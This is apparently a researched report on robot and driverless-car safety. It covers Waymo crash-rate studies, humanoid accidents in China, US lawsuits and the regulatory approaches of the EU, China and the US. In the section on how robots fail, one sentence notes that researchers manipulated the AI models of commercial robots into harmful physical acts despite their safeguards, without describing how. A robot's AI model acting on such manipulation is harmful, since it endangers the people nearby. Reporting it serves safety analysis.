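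An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, had similar results. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and cases where the automation was off or no real crash had happened. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they kept the 22% that they judged an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million, 68% below the human rate. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate.

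Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The researchers had to judge what a reasonable person would report, and a stricter judgement would change the rates.

Both studies depend on crash reports and mileage supplied by Waymo. The Cruise case shows that a company may misreport what happened, although Cruise hid the dragging rather than the crash, which would still have been counted. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that the cars are restricted to urban roads mapped in advance.

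Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's cars reliably with human drivers. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to have about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. A difference of one or two could easily be chance. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and it shows Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

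IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies do not have to disclose their mileage and no other company does. Cruise, whose permits California suspended, had 50 of the crashes that a driver would probably have reported, but outsiders could not work out its crash rate.

### Why the taxi regulators moved faster

| | Factory robots | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| First known US death | 1979 | 2018, in testing |
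| First specific requirements | Voluntary standard, 1986 | Crash reports for testing in California, 2014 |
| Usual way to stop an unsafe operator | OSHA cites the employer, who can contest it | The state suspends the permit |
| National crash or death records | No separate code for robots | Reports specific to automated driving |
| Public measure of use | None | Miles, from Waymo only |

A permit lets a regulator stop a company before an investigation is finished. An employer that contests an OSHA citation in good faith generally does not have to fix the hazard until the case is over. But because Cruise needed a permit, the California DMV was able to order its driverless taxis off the streets while investigators were still working, without a technical rule about what a car should do with a person trapped underneath.

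A fleet is also easier to suspend as a whole than a country's boilers were. Each boiler wore out in its own way, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation.

But the suspension applied to one company in one state. Cruise later resumed testing in Arizona, and other companies' cars kept running in San Francisco. The suspension also didn't create a general standard for how driverless cars should behave. In July 2026 NHTSA was still planning the first federal one, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define the driving skills such cars need and tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, almost 11 years after the death in Tempe.

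Particular failures prompted this plan. Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and self-driving cars had got in the way of emergency crews. Waymo's injury rate was far below that of human drivers at the time, just as the steamboat death rate was falling when Congress acted. Cars with a low average injury rate can still be dangerous in one situation, so regulators have good reason to look at both the average and the particular failures.

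The planned rules would also help the industry. NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no human will drive, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab. The French boiler rules of 1823 had a similar double purpose, since they set safety requirements and let high-pressure boilers back into the cities.

Better data on crash rates would require a smaller change. NHTSA already collects crash reports, and it could calculate a rate for every company if each one also had to report how many miles its cars drove and whether a human was at the wheel.

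## Humanoid and delivery robots run by AI models: how they fail and whom they have hurt

Press reports, videos and lawsuits describe more than a dozen accidents and near misses with humanoid and delivery robots between 2023 and 2026. The worst reported injuries are four lost teeth and an alleged spinal fracture. In most of the humanoid cases, the robot seems to have been performing a stored routine or under an operator's control, so these accidents are better evidence about operators and missing barriers than about AI models.

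### From a camera image to a movement

When someone tells a humanoid to put a cup on a shelf, its cameras photograph the scene, and a vision-language-action model converts the pictures and words into tokens, the numbered units that language models process. The model then predicts the next movement much as a chatbot predicts the next word, a process Perlo and colleagues describe as next-token prediction. Software turns the prediction into target positions for the arms, hands and legs. A large model typically repeats this a few to a few dozen times a second.

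A faster controller then carries out the movement. Several hundred times a second or more, it reads the angles of the joints and the tilt of the body and adjusts each motor. In a walking robot it also has to keep the body above the feet. If the centre of mass is at height h and sits a small distance x₀ to one side of the point of support, and nothing corrects it, then after t seconds the distance has grown to roughly

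x = x₀ × cosh(t ÷ √(h ÷ g))

Here g is 9.8 metres per second squared, and cosh soon grows exponentially. For a centre of mass at a height h of 0.9 metres, √(h ÷ g) is 0.3 seconds. An error of 1 centimetre becomes 2.7 centimetres after half a second and nearly 14 after a full second, when the robot probably can't recover without taking a step. A model that chose movements five times a second would get about five attempts to correct the error in that second, each based on a slightly old picture.

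Engineers keep a robot's safety functions separate from the AI model so that a mistake in the model does not also disable them. These functions can slow or stop the robot whatever command the model sends. They check simple quantities such as speed, force and the distance to the nearest person, much as factory arms without fences must keep a minimum distance from people.

Many humanoid robots in public places do not use a large AI model. An operator starts a stored routine from a handheld remote, and the software only has to keep the robot upright while it performs the routine. That software may be a trained neural network, so a robot can be "run by AI" without choosing what to do.

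Delivery robots are mechanically simpler than humanoids. Most are wheeled boxes that don't need to balance, and a remote operator can take over when one gets stuck.

### Why cutting the power makes a humanoid fall

Bolts hold a factory robot arm to the floor, and brakes hold its joints when the power goes off, so cutting the power is usually the safest response to an emergency. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay standing, and without power its knees fold. Brakes on the joints would not solve this, because a robot that froze in mid-step would topple.

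If a stiff rod 1.7 metres tall tips over from standing, its top hits the ground at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second (16 miles per hour). A robot whose knees fold would land more slowly. But if it weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall still releases about 550 joules, as much as dropping a 28-kilogram weight from two metres.

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes a stop that cuts the power at once, a controlled stop that then cuts the power, and a controlled stop that leaves the power on. It does not allow the third as an emergency stop. A humanoid therefore needs a moment to reach a safe posture before it loses power, and during that moment it depends on software that may be what failed.

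Agility Robotics, an American maker, unveiled a possible answer on 15 September 2026, a humanoid designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Cutting the robot's power should do much less harm when it is kneeling, because more of its body is on the floor and it has less far to fall. Kneeling helps only if the robot detects the person in time.

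Humanoids also fall without anyone switching them off. On 22 October 2026, the Chinese company Unitree's H2-X failed a side flip at a company event in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree had unveiled the robot the day before, intends it for security and rescue work, and had released a video of it kicking in a car door. A humanoid from another Chinese company, XPeng, fell on stage in Shenzhen, according to the OECD's AI-written summary *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither source mentions anyone hurt by these falls. The evidence that a fall has injured anyone is weak. Feedbagel's *Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks child during public demonstration in China*, a machine-written digest, mentions a Unitree G1 that lost its balance at a show earlier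 in 2026 and injured a man's nose.

### Misperception, wrong movements and lost contact

A robot that misreads its surroundings can carry out a plan that suits a different scene. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how such an error grows as it passes through the system. The robot misclassifies an object, reasons from the mistake, makes an unsafe plan and moves dangerously. Perlo and colleagues add that the plan may look plausible, which would make it harder for a person watching to step in.

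In March 2026 a humanoid robot dancing in a shopping mall in Shaanxi hit a child in the face with its arm and kept dancing. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), another AI-written summary, attributes this to the robot's failure to detect the child. But the robot may not have been using any function that detects people, and if so, calling the incident an AI malfunction is misleading.

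Even robots with such functions can't be relied on in a crowd. Zhou Di, a senior engineer, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that people easily block a robot's sensors, that children run suddenly, and that a robot avoids obstacles less reliably while it is moving (胡, 2026, *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*). Zhou also said that many shows do not reduce the robot's force or range of movement, because a gentler routine looks less impressive.

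A robot may also move in a way nobody intended. One cause is what Perlo and colleagues call the reality gap, the difference between the simulation a model learned in and the world it has to act in. Outsiders can rarely tell what went wrong. In February 2025 Unitree's H1 jerked its head toward festival visitors behind a barrier, and staff stopped it before it hurt anyone. The Asia Business Daily quotes the maker's explanation, "program settings or sensor errors", which is too broad to identify the cause. Another humanoid malfunctioned at a university event in Xi'an and grabbed a student, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robocop T800 Patrols Chinese Streets*.

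On 3 February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path in a Chengdu shopping mall and moved toward the spectators. It knocked over an elderly person in the front row, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek). Witnesses in The Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said the spectator collided with the robot while trying to get out of its way. The difference might matter in court, but in both accounts the accident began when the robot approached the crowd.

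Sometimes the dangerous movement is the one the software was meant to produce. In December 2025 a G1 kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements in a test, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). A robot that perfectly copies a person's kick will hit anyone standing in front of it, even if the person safely kicked empty air.

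Lost connections cause trouble for robots that depend on a distant computer or a remote operator. A delivery robot can stop, though it may do so in the middle of a road, but a humanoid has to keep balancing, so its balance controller must be on board. Short delays matter too, since a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 centimetres during a half-second delay.

The operator's remote can also be the quickest way to stop the robot. Heute's *KI-Roboter kickt Fernsteuerung aus Hand von Entwickler* (September 2026) reported that a humanoid in China had kicked the remote out of a developer's hand. If that remote held the only stop button, nobody could have stopped the robot until someone picked up the remote.

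Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate the AI models in some commercial robots into causing harmful physical acts despite the models' safeguards. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

### Who was controlling the robots that hurt spectators in China

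The table lists five injuries to spectators in China for which press reports give the location and some description of what the robot was doing.

| Date and place | Injury | What the robot was doing | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Xiangyang | Girl of 5 lost four teeth | Moving under a staff member's control | None, according to her mother |
| February 2026, Chengdu | Elderly spectator bruised | Left its preset path | None |
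| March 2026, Linyi | Boy struck by a leg | Martial arts routine | Cordon, which he had crossed |
| March 2026, Shaanxi | Child hit in the face | Dance routine | Not reported |
| June 2026, Urumqi | Boy kicked in the stomach | Martial arts routine | None |

A video of a robot kicking a boy in Urumqi drew worldwide attention. The kick happened on 1 June, Children's Day in China, at an amusement park in the city's botanical garden. The boy's parents went to the police, and he was not seriously hurt, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes the robot only as "likely" a Unitree G1 and treats the cause of the kick as not established.

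Accounts differ on who or what was controlling the robot. The parents said that staff were operating it and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from RT en Español, a Russian state broadcaster. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* describes a scripted routine. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that such shows generally use programmed moves and that robots like the G1 are poor at avoiding sudden changes around them.

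These accounts are compatible, because an operator can press a button that starts a stored kick. Most probably a staff member started the routine, the boy came too close, and the robot had no reliable way to detect him. No account gives evidence that a vision-language-action model chose the kick. But nobody has published the robot's logs, so this explanation remains an inference from how such shows usually work.

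Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons, which is probably too low. If a leg with an effective mass of 2 kilograms moves at 3 metres per second and stops in a fiftieth of a second, it pushes with 300 newtons on average. Lim's figure is below the 140 newtons that the 2016 document on fenceless robots suggested as a limit for steady pressure on an adult worker's chest. But the document's limits were written for adults at work, so they don't apply to a small child's face or stomach.

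The cause of the Xiangyang accident is clearer. On 12 November 2025 a kindergarten class visiting the city's science museum stood around a robot. The mother of a five-year-old girl in the class watched the museum's recordings. She says the robot approached under a staff member's control, took two steps and made a spinning kick that hit her daughter's upper lip. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), from the Yangtse Evening Post's news service, reports that the girl lost one front tooth at once and another soon after, and that two more came out during treatment because the gum was damaged. She needed three stitches and has had five laser treatments for the scar.

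A museum official said that the operator, an employee of the exhibition company Anda Chuangzhan, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot by mistake. The official called the event a rehearsal, not a scheduled show. The mother disputed that, pointing to a museum video from two months earlier that invited the public to dance with the robot. The company offered 20,000 yuan (about $2,800) on top of medical costs, and the family asked for 150,000 yuan in all. They settled by early September 2026 on terms the museum would not disclose. The museum's statement is fairly strong evidence of operator error, although the museum also had a reason to blame another company's employee.

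In Linyi, staff put a cordon around four performing robots and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. The rental company said that once a robot had received a command, it could not interrupt the routine in time. Opening an interlocked gate in a factory fence stops the robot, but crossing a cordon does not.

Operating one of these robots takes little skill or money. A former rental worker told 胡 that a quick learner could master the common models in an hour or two and that operators needed no licence. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the price of a leading maker's humanoid fell to 99,000 yuan (about $14,000) in 2025 and that some new models cost less than 10,000 yuan. The manager of an amusement park told the magazine that anyone who could afford a robot could enter the business. That park voluntarily uses four trained operators and clears people away before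 any large movement.

People can also misuse a humanoid that works properly. Police in Macau took away a remotely controlled humanoid after it frightened a woman in her seventies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *It Snuck Up Behind an Elderly Woman*.

### The lawsuits in the United States

In the autumn of 2023, a delivery robot knocked down Trudy Perez, 73, while she was working as a parking garage attendant at Arizona State University in Tempe. According to her lawsuit, the robot crossed in front of her, then reversed and hit her as she walked behind it. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that, according to the university police report, the robot then drove away and reversed a second time. Starship Technologies, which runs the robots, gave the police video from the machine.

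Her injury is partly in dispute. The officer who responded recorded a cut on her arm, while the suit alleges that doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture and that her impairment is lifelong. Both could be right, since an officer can't see a fractured spine. No court has yet decided whether Starship was at fault. The robot may have reversed twice because it failed to detect a person behind it, planned a bad route or followed a remote instruction, and each cause would need a different repair. Arizona requires a person to monitor such robots remotely, according to a lawyer quoted by KYMA, so the case may depend partly on what that person could see.

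A cyclist in New Jersey says a delivery robot struck him, and he plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*).

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to the complaint, he had warned managers that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. It also says that one robot malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure called the allegations false and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Both sides have a stake in being believed. The claim about skulls is about what the robots could do, and doesn't allege that they injured anyone. A trial might make public impact tests that a company would normally keep private.

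None of these accidents killed anyone, and the press accounts of them mention no recall. Older kinds of robot still kill workers. On 21 September 2026, at a food plant in Goseong, South Korea, a pallet-loading machine crushed a contractor in his forties who was tidying products inside it. 설 (2026) reports in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* that staff had stopped the machine to deal with a fault and restarted it without noticing him. He died four days later. The accident had nothing to do with AI models and closely resembles the American deaths that Layne counted, most of which happened during maintenance.

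### How many robots there are, and why nobody has an injury rate

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate reported by the trade site HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth, so more of these robots are going to places with crowds and children.

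The number of robots in use in December 2026 is probably in the tens of thousands. It differs from the 38,000 shipped because some of those are in warehouses or laboratories, some have broken, and some robots from earlier years still work. Far fewer probably choose their own movements with a large model. HumanoidMegaHub reported that month, as notable news, that Amazon was running a 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots.

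Delivery robots are harder to count because the figures come from individual companies. Starship said in October 2025 that it had more than 2,700.

An injury rate calculated from the table is nearly worthless. Four of the injuries happened in 2026, or about one for every 10,000 of the 38,000 robots shipped worldwide, but all four happened in China. Many of the robots had been working for only a few weeks, and a robot that dances in a mall every weekend is near far more people than one in a laboratory. If the press missed nine injuries in ten, the true rate would be ten times higher.

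The press has probably missed many incidents. The Xiangyang injury became national news only in August 2026, nine months after it happened, when the family and the companies could not agree on compensation. If they had settled quickly, the public might never have heard of it. The former rental worker told 胡 that colleagues' robots had bumped into children at shows, and newspapers seldom report such minor knocks.

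In China, accident reporting for robots in public places was still only a proposal from experts in August 2026. Chinese police issue a document that divides the blame after a road accident, but no equivalent exists for robot accidents, so a victim who can't reach a settlement has to go to court. Insurers have almost no past claims to work from, according to a lawyer whom 胡 interviewed.

Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that injuries in factories rose after employers introduced AI-controlled robots. Robots hitting people could explain the rise, but so could a faster pace of work, and an injury rate can't be calculated without hours of exposure.

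Makers and operators could supply much of the data needed to calculate an injury rate per hour that robots operate near people, because robots can log when they run and what commands they receive. In Xiangyang, the girl's family repeatedly asked for the robot's running log and the operator's training records. By late August 2026, nine months after the accident, nobody had given them either.

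## The rules being written for these robots in Europe, China and the United States

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require companies that sell certain robots in Europe to build in something like the running log that the family in Xiangyang asked for. A European family couldn't demand to see the log, because the regulation reserves the data for national authorities. China has so far published a plan for standards, and the United States has barred new models of foreign-made robots for reasons of national security.

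### What Europe will require

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies directly in every member state. It covers most machines with a motor and moving parts, from saws to humanoids, and sets safety goals without prescribing designs. For example, a machine must not start unexpectedly, and a fault in its control logic must not create a danger. It must also withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to make it dangerous. These should include manipulating a robot's AI model, which researchers have done with commercial robots.

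Some requirements apply specifically to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can work with varying degrees of autonomy:

- The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space".
- Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.
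- The maker's risk assessment must cover dangers that could arise as the machine's behaviour changes in the ways the maker intended.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators what it is about to do and why.

The third of these is vague. Perlo and colleagues ask whether correcting a highly autonomous robot means adjusting it while it moves, sending it a new model or something else, and who is supposed to do it.

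Some of the general requirements would have been relevant to the accidents in China. Once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, and a lost connection must not create a danger. The rental company in Linyi said its robots could not interrupt a routine in time, which would be hard to reconcile with the first rule.

The rules on stopping also allow for humanoids. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the power to its motors, but the Regulation allows a monitored stop with the power on where the machine's work requires it. An emergency stop must not create new risks and may trigger protective movements, so a robot could kneel before losing power. The Regulation also requires a machine to be stable enough not to fall. No maker can promise that of a two-legged robot, but where current technology can't meet a goal, the maker only has to come as close as possible.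 Engineers usually define in a standard how close that must be.

The Regulation doesn't cover equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks, though an ordinary humanoid hired for a park show probably isn't such equipment. It also excludes household appliances covered by EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, and a company might argue that a home robot is one of these. At trade fairs, companies may demonstrate machines that don't comply if they post a sign saying so and take adequate measures to protect people.

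### When an outside body must check the robot

Conformity assessment is the check, before sale, that a product meets the rules. Makers of most machines do it themselves. For a short list of machines and parts, the maker must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do the checking. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's whole quality system or verify each machine.

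Humanoids are not on the list. It does include safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, and machines with such systems built in, though in those machines the notified body has to check only the built-in systems. So whether a humanoid needs this check depends on which part of it learns.

| What the maker sells | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| A robot with a self-evolving, learned system that performs a safety function | A notified body, for that system only |
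| A conventional sensor for detecting people, sold as a safety component | The maker, if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it follows them; otherwise a notified body |
| A robot whose AI model chooses its movements, with separate conventional safety functions | The maker |

A vision-language-action model could therefore control every movement of a humanoid without any outside body having to examine the model. The Regulation gives makers a commercial reason, as well as the engineering one, to keep safety functions separate from the model. This makes sense if the conventional safety functions can prevent every serious injury, but a force limit won't stop a robot from putting a pan of hot oil where a child can reach it.

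The Regulation also does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate among AI practitioners and lawyers about what it covers. Many robots use a model that learned during development and no longer changes. The extra requirements don't apply to these robots if the term covers only machines that keep learning after sale, but they apply to many of them if it covers anything built with machine learning. According to INRS, the French workplace safety institute, the European Commission plans to publish a guide to the Regulation's terms by January 2027. Makers may therefore get the guide in the same month that they have to comply.

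The Regulation guards against the conflict of interest that weakened American steamboat inspections after 1838. A notified body's staff must have no role in making or selling the machines they assess, and their pay can't depend on how many assessments they do or on the results. But none of the procedures requires anyone to examine a particular robot again after its sale. Member states may add their own rules on how people use machines.

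Software updates are a further difficulty. Someone who modifies a machine in a way that creates a new hazard and calls for new protective measures takes on the maker's duties, including a new conformity assessment, but only if the maker did not foresee or plan the change. A company that announces from the start that it will send its robots new AI models could argue that each update was planned.

### How the AI Act fits in

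The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. It sets requirements for training data, record-keeping and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. AI that performs a safety function in a machine counts as high-risk if EU machinery law requires an outside check of the machine, so some robot makers expected to have to comply with both laws.

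In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it was published on 24 July. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for AI built into products to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery to a group of products that, according to the amending text, are for most purposes not directly subject to the AI Act.

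The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and reflect its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces the text. The Commission can add the requirements through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object within two months, or four if they extend the period. The American steamboat inspectors' board gained a similar power to change technical rules in 1871.

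KAN, the German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, describes the machinery amendment in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late proposal that was contentious for a long time. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, blame the amendment on sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They fear that workers will go without AI-specific protection until August 2028 and then get a weaker version.

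The first fear is partly misplaced. The delay comes mainly from the postponement, since under the same amendments the AI Act's duties for AI in products would not have applied before August 2028 anyway. The Machinery Regulation's rule on recording safety decisions starts in January 2027 and would cover the forklift's brake if the brake's software counts as self-evolving. The second fear is harder to dismiss, because the Commission has not yet settled the details. Ståhl and Romani also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could remove systems such as AI-supported braking from the high-risk category.

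Incident reporting may be the most important of the postponed duties. Until the new requirements apply, Europe will have no rule for AI safety systems in robots equivalent to the American crash-reporting order.

### The missing ISO standards

A company can meet the Regulation's goals in any way it can justify. Usually it will follow a harmonised standard, which is one that European standards bodies have adopted at the Commission's request. If the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the goals the standard covers. Without a listed standard, the company has to show how its machine meets each goal.

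No such standard yet fully covers a humanoid that walks around a factory. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a guide in the French trade magazine Robot Magazine, reports that the guide reviewed five ISO texts relevant to the safety of humanoid and legged robots. None had been published by September 2026.

| Text | Subject | Stage in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
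| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including two-legged ones | In preparation, with no publication date |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots | Final approval |
| Other texts | Subjects include legged movement and data for humanoids | In preparation |

The new ISO 13482 has taken longer than Perlo and colleagues expected, since they cite it as a 2025 standard. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) pairs ISO 25785-1 with ISO 26058-1, which covers mobile robots that stay upright without power. It also mentions TR R15.108, an American technical report that gives engineers optional guidance on the hazards of two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots.

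ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, is responsible for these standards and also wrote the current ISO 10218 for factory robots. Its members are national standards bodies, and many of the experts they send come from companies that make or use robots. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), part 1 of ISO 10218 does not cover service robots, consumer products or places open to the public, so it would not have applied to the robots that hurt children in shopping malls.

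The standard that applies to a humanoid also depends on its job. The same model might come under one standard on a production line and another when it shows visitors around, so the guide advises buyers to define the job before they talk to a manufacturer.

If the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request, miss its deadline or deliver unsuitable standards, the Commission can write its own technical specifications. American states had no such fallback when they adopted the ASME boiler code. Even with this fallback, a humanoid maker that wants to sell in Europe in early 2027 will probably have neither a standard nor a specification to follow. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months, by about April 2028, which is before Europe's new AI requirements have to apply.

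### China's plan for standards

On 28 February 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released the Humanoid Robot and Embodied AI Standard System. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* calls it the first national standard system solely for these machines and says it gives the industry explicit regulatory markings.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) classifies China's system as a national standardisation framework that sets priorities in six areas. Such a framework is more a plan than a law. It identifies the standards a country needs, and experts then write them. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones, so the plan's effect on robot makers will depend on which kind the government chooses for safety. Liu considers technical definitions and safety classes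 essential groundwork but notes that the framework does not require anyone to report regularly where robots are working or what effects they have.

The plan came out three and a half months after the injury in Xiangyang, but it is unlikely to have been a response, because the injury became national news only in August. China may still regulate these robots before the United States does. Perlo and colleagues expect China to introduce some of the world's most comprehensive rules on embodied AI, and cite its recent controls on software updates for self-driving cars.

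### The American ban on foreign robots

In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment in the United States, added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. New models can't get the approval they generally need before anyone can import or sell them. Officials worry that foreign actors could use imported robots to spy, collect sensitive data or interfere with machines at American sites, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026), which collects AI-written summaries of American trade reports.

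The listing covers connected ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), sense their surroundings with cameras or lidar, and use navigation software. For a robot to count as American, domestic parts must make up 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. Federal purchases are exempt, and the Department of War can grant companies conditional approval in four to eight weeks.

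The listing contains no safety rule, so an American humanoid that can't detect a child in front of it passes, while a foreign one with excellent sensors and no accidents fails. Koetsier puts China's share of humanoid shipments at 95%, so the listing may still reduce injuries, but only by keeping robots out.

The robotics industry is divided over the listing. MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in Boston, surveyed 14 companies in August. Six called it beneficial, six called it harmful and two expected no effect. Companies that already manufactured in the United States tended to like it. The FCC makes access to the American market depend on where the parts come from, whereas the French ordinance of 1823 made access depend on safety measures.

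Other American authorities could write safety rules. OSHA can act against employers but does not protect shoppers or children at a show. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of household goods. It can also set mandatory standards for them, but by law it must rely on a voluntary standard if that would reduce the risk enough and most companies would follow it. A robot that an entertainment company rents to a shopping mall doesn't clearly fall under either agency. Perlo and colleagues say it is unclear which federal body would oversee robots other than vehicles.

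US states may be better placed to act, because a state could require permits for humanoids in public places, as California does for driverless taxis, without first deciding how a humanoid should be built.

### Is slow government the main risk?

Liu argues that the biggest risk of embodied AI is governance lag, the growing gap between how fast companies deploy robots and how fast public institutions can see the effects and respond. Liu divides this lag into observational lag, the time before deployment and its effects become visible; institutional lag, the time from a confirmed signal to a real response; and distributive lag, the time before help reaches the workers and regions that lose out. Liu reasons that each one makes other harms worse, since governments can't limit harm they have not noticed.

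Liu is mainly concerned with jobs and the concentration of economic power, but the idea also applies to injuries. Liu counts a response only if it changes an enforceable duty, starts a formal regulatory or competition review, or delivers funding or other material help, so statements and early consultations don't count. By this test, China's framework and the ISO drafts have not ended the lag on robot safety, but the Machinery Regulation will partly end it. The FCC listing changes an enforceable duty, but not one concerned with accidents.

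The case for calling governance lag the *biggest* risk is weaker. Liu concedes that it won't always cause more direct harm than job losses. Liu also notes that robots running general AI models are mostly still in research, pilots or early commercial use, and that purchase costs, certification and work on each site may slow their spread. American steamboats also became safer per mile during the decades when Congress had no effective law. How much harm slow regulation does therefore depends on what makers and operators do in the meantime.

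Perlo and colleagues doubt that consumer-safety laboratories used to testing materials and locks could judge a robot that moves freely through homes and schools. They want national authorities to certify robots before public use, with requirements that depend on the danger, so that a toy and a self-driving limousine face different tests. They also want clearer rules on liability, since an injured person might blame the user who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the maker. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 offers one model, making an authorised company legally responsible while a car drives itself.

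They also say the EU contradicts itself, because the Machinery Regulation requires a year of safety data while the AI Act requires at least six months of logs. This objection is weak, since a maker that keeps its logs for a year would meet both requirements.

Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, has urged American policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards to binding regulation. Agility has an obvious interest in that outcome. Bracy's *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* reports that a special envoy gave the European Commission a blueprint for industrial AI on 30 November 2026. The blueprint calls robotics Europe's next industrial opportunity, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that innovation must reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months, not years".

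The worry that rules will freeze designs has some basis. Liu cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hardest to change once they are clear. Fixed technical rules are the most likely to freeze a design. France kept its formula for boiler plates for almost 37 years, and ISO took from 2011 to 2025 to revise ISO 10218. The Machinery Regulation mostly avoids this by setting goals, but its list of products that need outside checks could still influence designs. A maker might choose a conventional sensor over a learned one that recognises children better, to avoid a check by a notified body.

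Perlo and colleagues also fear hasty rules. They expect a disaster or a sudden breakthrough to make robots a political priority, and they warn that lawmakers who ignore existing rules could make robots less safe. They would prefer that lawmakers fill gaps in the current laws on robots, vehicles and AI rather than start again.

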